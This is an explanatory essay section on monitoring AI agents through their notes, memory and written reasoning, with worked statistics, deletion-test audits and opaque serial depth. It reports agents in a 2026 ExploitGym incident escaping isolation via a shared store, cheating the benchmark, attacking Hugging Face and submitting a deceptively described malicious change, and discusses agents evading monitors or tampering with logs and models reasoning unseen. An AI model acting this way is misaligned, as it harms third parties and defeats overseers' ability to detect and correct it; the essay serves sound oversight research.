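| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Good runs | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

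The reviewer finds 14 of the 20 bad runs, a recall of 70%. Of the 24 runs it flags, 14 are bad, a precision of 58%. A flagged run is about 29 times as likely to be bad as a run picked at random.

Suppose the company deletes the notes, runs everything again, and finds that the agent goes wrong just as often and in the same situations. The notes had no effect on the agent, but the reviewer's 70% and 58% are unchanged, so the notes still work fairly well as a warning system.

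Common measures of monitorability capture this diagnostic value. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of good cases that it correctly passes. Here that gives

$$\frac{14}{20} \times \frac{970}{980} \approx 0.69$$

and the score would be the same if the notes had caused every bad run. The tests behind it ask a monitor to infer something from the reasoning, such as whether the researchers had altered the prompt, which steps the model used, or whether the response has some property. None of these requires the text to have caused the action.

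The score also doesn't depend on how rare bad runs are, but the reviewer's workload does. If only 20 of 10,000 runs were bad and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, the reviewer would flag 14 runs correctly and about 102 falsely. Precision would fall to 12%, while the score would stay at 0.69. With only 20 bad runs, the estimate of recall would also be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

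### Correcting the note and correcting the agent

If an agent's notes are evidence of how it behaves but don't cause that behavior, editing them won't fix the behavior. An engineer who finds the note "tests not needed here" might change it to "always run the tests" and consider the problem solved, but the agent would keep skipping tests. The edit would also make the problem harder for the next reviewer to notice, because the note would now look fine.

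Training an agent to write better notes could have the same result on a larger scale. If the company in the example rewarded the agent for notes without worrying content, the reviewer might flag nothing while the 20 bad runs continued. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that training a model directly on how its reasoning looks may make the text a less faithful account of its decisions. They don't rule out such training, because it might also make models reason more safely.

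Finding nothing suspicious in an agent's notes is only weak evidence that the run was safe. In the example, 6 of the 976 unflagged runs were bad, or 0.6%, compared with 2% of all runs. Clean notes therefore lower the estimated risk by about two thirds, which is useful but far from enough to approve a dangerous action. A clean plan may be even weaker evidence, because on three of Oota and colleagues' benchmarks agents carried out their own plans completely and in order in fewer than half of runs. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that when a model can do a task without writing anything down, reading its reasoning can catch some misbehaviour but "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

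Correcting a note can help if the note affects what the agent does, but the overseer has to know what it will make the agent do. In *The Memory Trap*, the note that a user did not want to be asked for confirmation sounded harmless and came from a harmless chore, so a reviewer would have needed to imagine the $1.2 million payment to see the danger. It is safer to consider, for each standing rule, the worst task the agent might apply it to.

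### When agents read each other's messages

An incident in July 2026 shows how far such influence can spread when agents share records. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them discovered a shared software store where they could leave messages, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, mostly about ways to cheat on the benchmark. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

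The agent that started the message board gave its unfinished research to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and those agents often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this one agent. An agent's posts also stayed on the board when the software reset its workspace and returned its memory to an earlier state.

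On July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents dropped other work to use it. The investigators counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The investigators didn't intervene by deleting messages and rerunning the agents. Some agents might have thought of attacking Hugging Face without the board, since many had the same goal and nearly all ran on the same model. But the agents worked in separate environments, so an agent that used another's method soon after it appeared on the board most likely got it there. The same reasoning applies to the refund amounts in MERIT, which existed only in the agent's memory. It is less certain how much the messages changed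 a typical agent's behaviour, because the investigation covered only agents that used the board and so had no comparison group.

The board would also have given anyone reading it ample warning. By the afternoon of July 11, an estimated 60% of its messages and files concerned the attack. But the board wasn't an official memory store, so an overseer wouldn't have known to check it. A list of records to review therefore has to include every place where one agent can write and another can read.

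Reviewing notes before they are reused makes most sense when one mistake can reach many agents. The same applies to a lesson that the software retrieves often, a skill that every new session loads, or a standing rule about permissions. Usage counts can help reviewers choose what to read. Harm may also be concentrated in a few notes, as it was in MemGovern's library, so a reviewer may not need to read everything.

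### Summaries and source logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues could not read them all and used AI agents to analyse them. The agents' summaries sometimes left out the most important details. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look innocent. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

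An agent's summary of its own work may omit a failed command because the final version worked, or an unauthorised one because the agent treated it as irrelevant. An overseer who reads only summaries therefore needs access to the full log.

WikiTrace links lessons to their source logs to help the agent, but the links would help a reviewer too. If an agent stopped asking for confirmation, a reviewer could follow the link from the relevant lesson to its source log and see that the user was talking about an old to-do file. The reviewer could then limit the lesson to that kind of chore instead of deleting it.

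A link shows where a lesson came from, but not whether the lesson affects anything. Using links also means the company has to keep the full logs, which may contain passwords or customers' personal details. Reading logs can also be expensive. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of model credits over six days on site, or roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also covered the messages and other analysis. Even a full log can have gaps, and most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because of resets.

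*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) reports that recent incidents have left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. But agents can sometimes evade monitors or tamper with records, so Rein recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted input.

### Deletion tests as an audit

A company could routinely test whether its agents' notes affect their decisions. Each month, it might sample some past decisions, restore the agent to its state just before each one, and let it choose again. Some replays would keep the original note, some would replace it with filler, and some would use a version that recommends a different action. If neither change affects the choice, editing that note is unlikely to fix a problem.

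Such tests are expensive when failures are rare. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the notes had caused half of the 20 bad runs, so that deleting them would cut the failure rate from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the company would need about 2,300 runs with notes and 2,300 without. At $5 a run, testing this one question on one agent would cost $23,000. With 1,000 runs in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.2 percentage points, so finding 20 bad runs in each would not rule out that the notes cause about half of the failures.

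Replaying particular decisions takes less computation. The company could take the 14 bad runs that the reviewer flagged, go back to the point where each went wrong, and continue 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, for a total of 560 short replays. The replays with the note provide the rerun baseline, which is needed because the company picked these runs for having gone badly. The result would apply only to those 14 cases, not to the six bad runs whose notes looked clean.

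These tests also have to take place in a copy of the agent's environment, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A note may be all that keeps an agent away from a live database, so deleting it in the real environment would be reckless.

Notes that have no effect on one model may still affect its successor. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 took unsafe actions at very different rates after reading their own permission notes, so a company would have to repeat at least part of the audit whenever it changes the model.

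This isn't worth the work for most notes, but it makes sense for notes that many agents share, notes that permit or forbid something important, and cases where a company plans to rely on editing a note to fix a problem.

### Why models have had to reason in text

Reasoning traces have one advantage over other records because a model may need them to do hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud and distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where the model could manage without the text but tends to write it anyway. Text written out of propensity can still help an overseer, but a model might stop writing it.

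The argument that models need written text for some calculations comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce one token, a transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can't go back to an earlier layer within that pass. To send it back, the model has to write a token and then read it in a new pass. A calculation with more dependent steps than one pass can hold must therefore go through the text at some point.

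Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a number. They describe a model's computation as a network of simple operations and mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations between readable points:

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\ \mathrm{Depth}(f_u)$$

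Here $u$ is a readable point and $f_u$ is the function that computes it from earlier readable points. $\mathrm{Depth}$ is the length of the longest path in the shallowest network of reasonable size that computes the same function. No one can easily find that shallowest network, so the researchers calculate upper limits. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the limit with $T$ tokens of text is

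$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. The limit barely grows as the text gets longer, because each new token is another readable point. If the model instead reasoned for 1,000 steps by passing its hidden states back to itself, with no readable text between them, the limit would be about 1,000 times higher.

The measure depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a more specific rule based on natural language. Under either approach, the depth describes what a model could do without readable text, and a model may do much less. It also doesn't show which sentences mattered, because an agent that has to write something to solve a problem can still write a great deal that has no effect.

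### Reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. Since then, models have become able to do more without writing down their reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. The first ability improves as the base model (the version before later training) gets better at predicting text, and some architecture changes improve it further. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor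 through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also do more unwritten reasoning. This trend is hard to avoid because better prediction is a main goal of training.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. One test used mathematics problems, graded by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student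 about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's tests also found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training directly for monitorability improved it in several settings, both in models where it had degraded and in models where it hadn't. It is still unknown whether the improvement would survive further training.

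These trends also limit how much an overseer today can learn from the file-lock experiments, which used two small models. A newer model's trace may still be useful for diagnosis, but the overseer has less reason to expect it to contain the steps that led to the action.

Saved notes differ somewhat from written reasoning, because a stronger model can do more reasoning without writing it down but still can't work out a supplier's account number. If the only remaining copy is in a memory file, the agent has to get the number from that file, however capable the model is. The necessity argument for written reasoning is similar, but it relies on the limit on layers rather than the context reset. The argument for notes applies only to facts the agent can't look up or work out again, and an agent may be able to do something harmful without any such fact.

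It also applies only as long as the memory is text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a readable memory does not change a model's opaque serial depth. But if a model could save its hidden states and return to them in later sessions, it could keep extending a calculation that no one can read, and neither the model's size nor the length of its text would limit the depth.
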